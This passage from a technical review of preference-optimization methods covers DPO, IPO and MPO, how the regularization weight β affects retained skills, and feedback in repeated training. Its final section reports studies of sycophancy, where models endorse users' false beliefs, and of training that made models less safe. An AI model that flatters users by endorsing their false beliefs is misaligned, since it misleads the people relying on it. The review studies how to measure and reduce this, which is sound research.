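|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| GSM8K | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 67.1 |
| MATH | 17.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 16.0 |

DPO and IPO lowered all three scores. But DPO raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 4 to 7 percentage points, so the models did learn something from the preference data.

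The last column is for maximum preference optimization (MPO), the paper's own method. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other response in the pair, and it adds

−β · E[log π(y)], with y drawn from the data that trained the reference model.

The paper calls this an off-policy KL term because it needs no samples from the model being trained. If the reference model matches its training data, the term is equivalent to the forward-KL penalty discussed earlier. MPO gained 3 to 6 points on TruthfulQA, slightly less than DPO.

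In practice, though, adding the term means the model keeps training on HellaSwag and the math problems. Two of MPO's scores are higher than before preference training, which suggests that the term improves performance as well as preventing losses. The paper acknowledges that this could lead to overfitting. A fairer test would add the same data to DPO's training.

Another experiment in the paper is also a reason to be careful with the word "unrelated". When the researchers first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on dialogue instead of HellaSwag, DPO on the same preferences raised the HellaSwag score from 77.3 to 82.0. The two DPO models' final scores were within two points of each other, although one had risen and the other had fallen. DPO may therefore have eroded what the earlier fine-tuning on HellaSwag added, rather than a general ability.

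The paper did not try different regularization weights. The *GAW-PO* sweep described earlier provides better evidence on β, since such skills almost disappeared at β = 0.002. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) also swept β and measured how strongly models favored correct answers on fixed capability tests. Two training paths that ended at the same β produced measurably different results, so the final β alone is not enough to predict which skills survive.

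### Preferences that reinforce themselves

Developers often repeat preference training, using the latest model to write new responses and sometimes also as the new reference. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyze how this feedback affects IPO. For a single round, IPO's optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the average chance that y beats an opponent drawn from the distribution that produced the data. (The paper uses β for the inverse of this coefficient.)

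The mix of responses in the data can change which one the model produces most often. Suppose people choose A over B and A over C 55% of the time each, but B over C 90% of the time. If all three are equally common in the data, w is 0.53 for A and 0.62 for B, because B is so often chosen over C. At β = 0.1, with a uniform reference, the model then produces B 2.3 times as often as A, although most people prefer A. If the data contain only A and B, the model produces A more often. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that a response preferred to every other will rank first.

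Sampling from a trained model can also make its most likely responses even more likely. Suppose the first response beats the second 70% of the time, and the first and second beat a third 95% and 90% of the time, respectively. With uniform sampling, w for the first response exceeds w for the second by 0.15. Once the model stops producing the third response, the gap grows to 0.20, because w no longer includes comparisons with a response that both beat at similar rates. At β = 0.1, this raises the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's from 4.5 to 7.4.

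In the paper's model of repeated training, each round's reference is proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α), where π_t is the latest model and π_ref the original reference. With α = 0 the reference never changes, and with α = 1 it is always the latest model. A fraction λ of the responses comes from the latest model, and the rest from a fixed source.

A case with two responses shows the effect of α. If people prefer the first 80% of the time and the original reference is indifferent, each round changes the log-odds g of the first response to

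αg + 0.3/β.

The log-odds settle at 0.3/(β(1 − α)). At β = 1, the first response ends up with probability 57% when α = 0 and 95% when α = 0.9. Updating the reference with α = 0.9 therefore has the same effect as lowering β tenfold. When α = 1, the log-odds never settle. They grow by 0.3 every round at β = 1, and the second response eventually disappears at any β.

Preferences that form a cycle can instead make the model oscillate. Let each of three responses beat the next with probability 0.5 + a, as in a noisy game of rock-paper-scissors. Starting near equal probabilities, the model never settles if

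α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

With a = 0.3, α = 0.5 and all responses from the latest model, this happens when β is below 0.2. A separate theorem guarantees that the process settles when β is above 0.52. A higher β, a more stable reference and more data from a fixed source all help.

Chen and colleagues find similar behavior for DPO in theory, assuming that every round reaches its optimum. They tested this in simulations with four responses, based on ratings from the HelpSteer dataset, and did not train any language models. They constructed each preference by comparing two responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, so some of the cycles may come from this construction. Pang and colleagues improved accuracy on math problems over repeated rounds, so a few rounds can help when a program can check the answers.

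The refusal experiment suggests another way repeated training could go wrong. As a model becomes safer, more of its new pairs contain two refusals, and such pairs were among those that made the models in that experiment less safe.

### Sycophancy and safety

Few published studies appear to vary β in DPO and then measure sycophancy, overconfidence or safety. Few also seem to vary β when studying how training on a narrow kind of misconduct makes a model misbehave more broadly.

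*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the question theoretically, for RLHF with a KL penalty. It defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief. In the formula for the optimal policy, lowering β amplifies whichever behavior the reward favors. For example, if the reference model endorses a false belief 20% of the time and the reward for agreeing is 0.2 higher than for correcting the user, the optimal policy endorses the belief 23% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 0.1. If the reward instead favors correction, lowering β reduces sycophancy.

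Experiments on sycophancy have mostly varied the data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a student model learned from two teacher models' outputs on neutral topics. The student's sycophancy rate correlated with the ratio of the teachers' rates, so filtering out openly sycophantic examples may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. The paper compares several losses but lists only one β for each, such as 5 for DPO and 0.1 for IPO, so it doesn't show how β affects the result.

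*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used DPO with 1,000 pairs based on trivia questions to reduce sycophancy in two models. The data balanced prompts where the user holds a wrong opinion with prompts where the user is right, to keep the models from learning to disagree with everyone. A higher β could not replace this balance, because if every preferred response disagreed with the user, a higher β would only weaken or shorten the training toward disagreement.

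*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested adding an SFT term to a DPO baseline with Qwen3-8B, at weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.6, but standard DPO without the term performed best. On one of two datasets, even the standard DPO model improved on its training objective without matching the target rate for endorsing users' actions.

*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) comes closest to testing β itself. Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 UltraFeedback pairs and compared a fixed β of 0.2 with a method that adjusts β during training. The method raises β when the model is uncertain about a batch and when the average KL exceeds a target. Two language models judged the responses to 200 prompts for each behavior.

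On sycophancy, the judges preferred the adaptive model to the original in 77% of comparisons and to the model with a fixed β in 75%. On safety, they preferred the adaptive model to the original in only 30.5%, and all the other DPO models also did worse than the original. The adaptive model still won 83% of safety comparisons against the model with a fixed β. The same training appeared to reduce sycophancy but make the model less safe, and how β varied seemed to affect both.

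This is weak evidence about regularization strength. Chai compared fixed strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, but only on general UltraFeedback prompts. All runs used one random seed, and the two judges often disagreed. In a comparison with β-DPO, one judge preferred the adaptive model 91% of the time and the other 64%.

The paper's account of β is also inconsistent. It describes a high β as causing excessive drift from the reference, but its controller raises β to reduce drift. Either effect is possible in a run of only 120 steps. Measuring sycophancy and safety at several fixed values of β, and at matched KL, would show whether the benefit comes from staying closer to the reference or from training harder on uncertain pairs.
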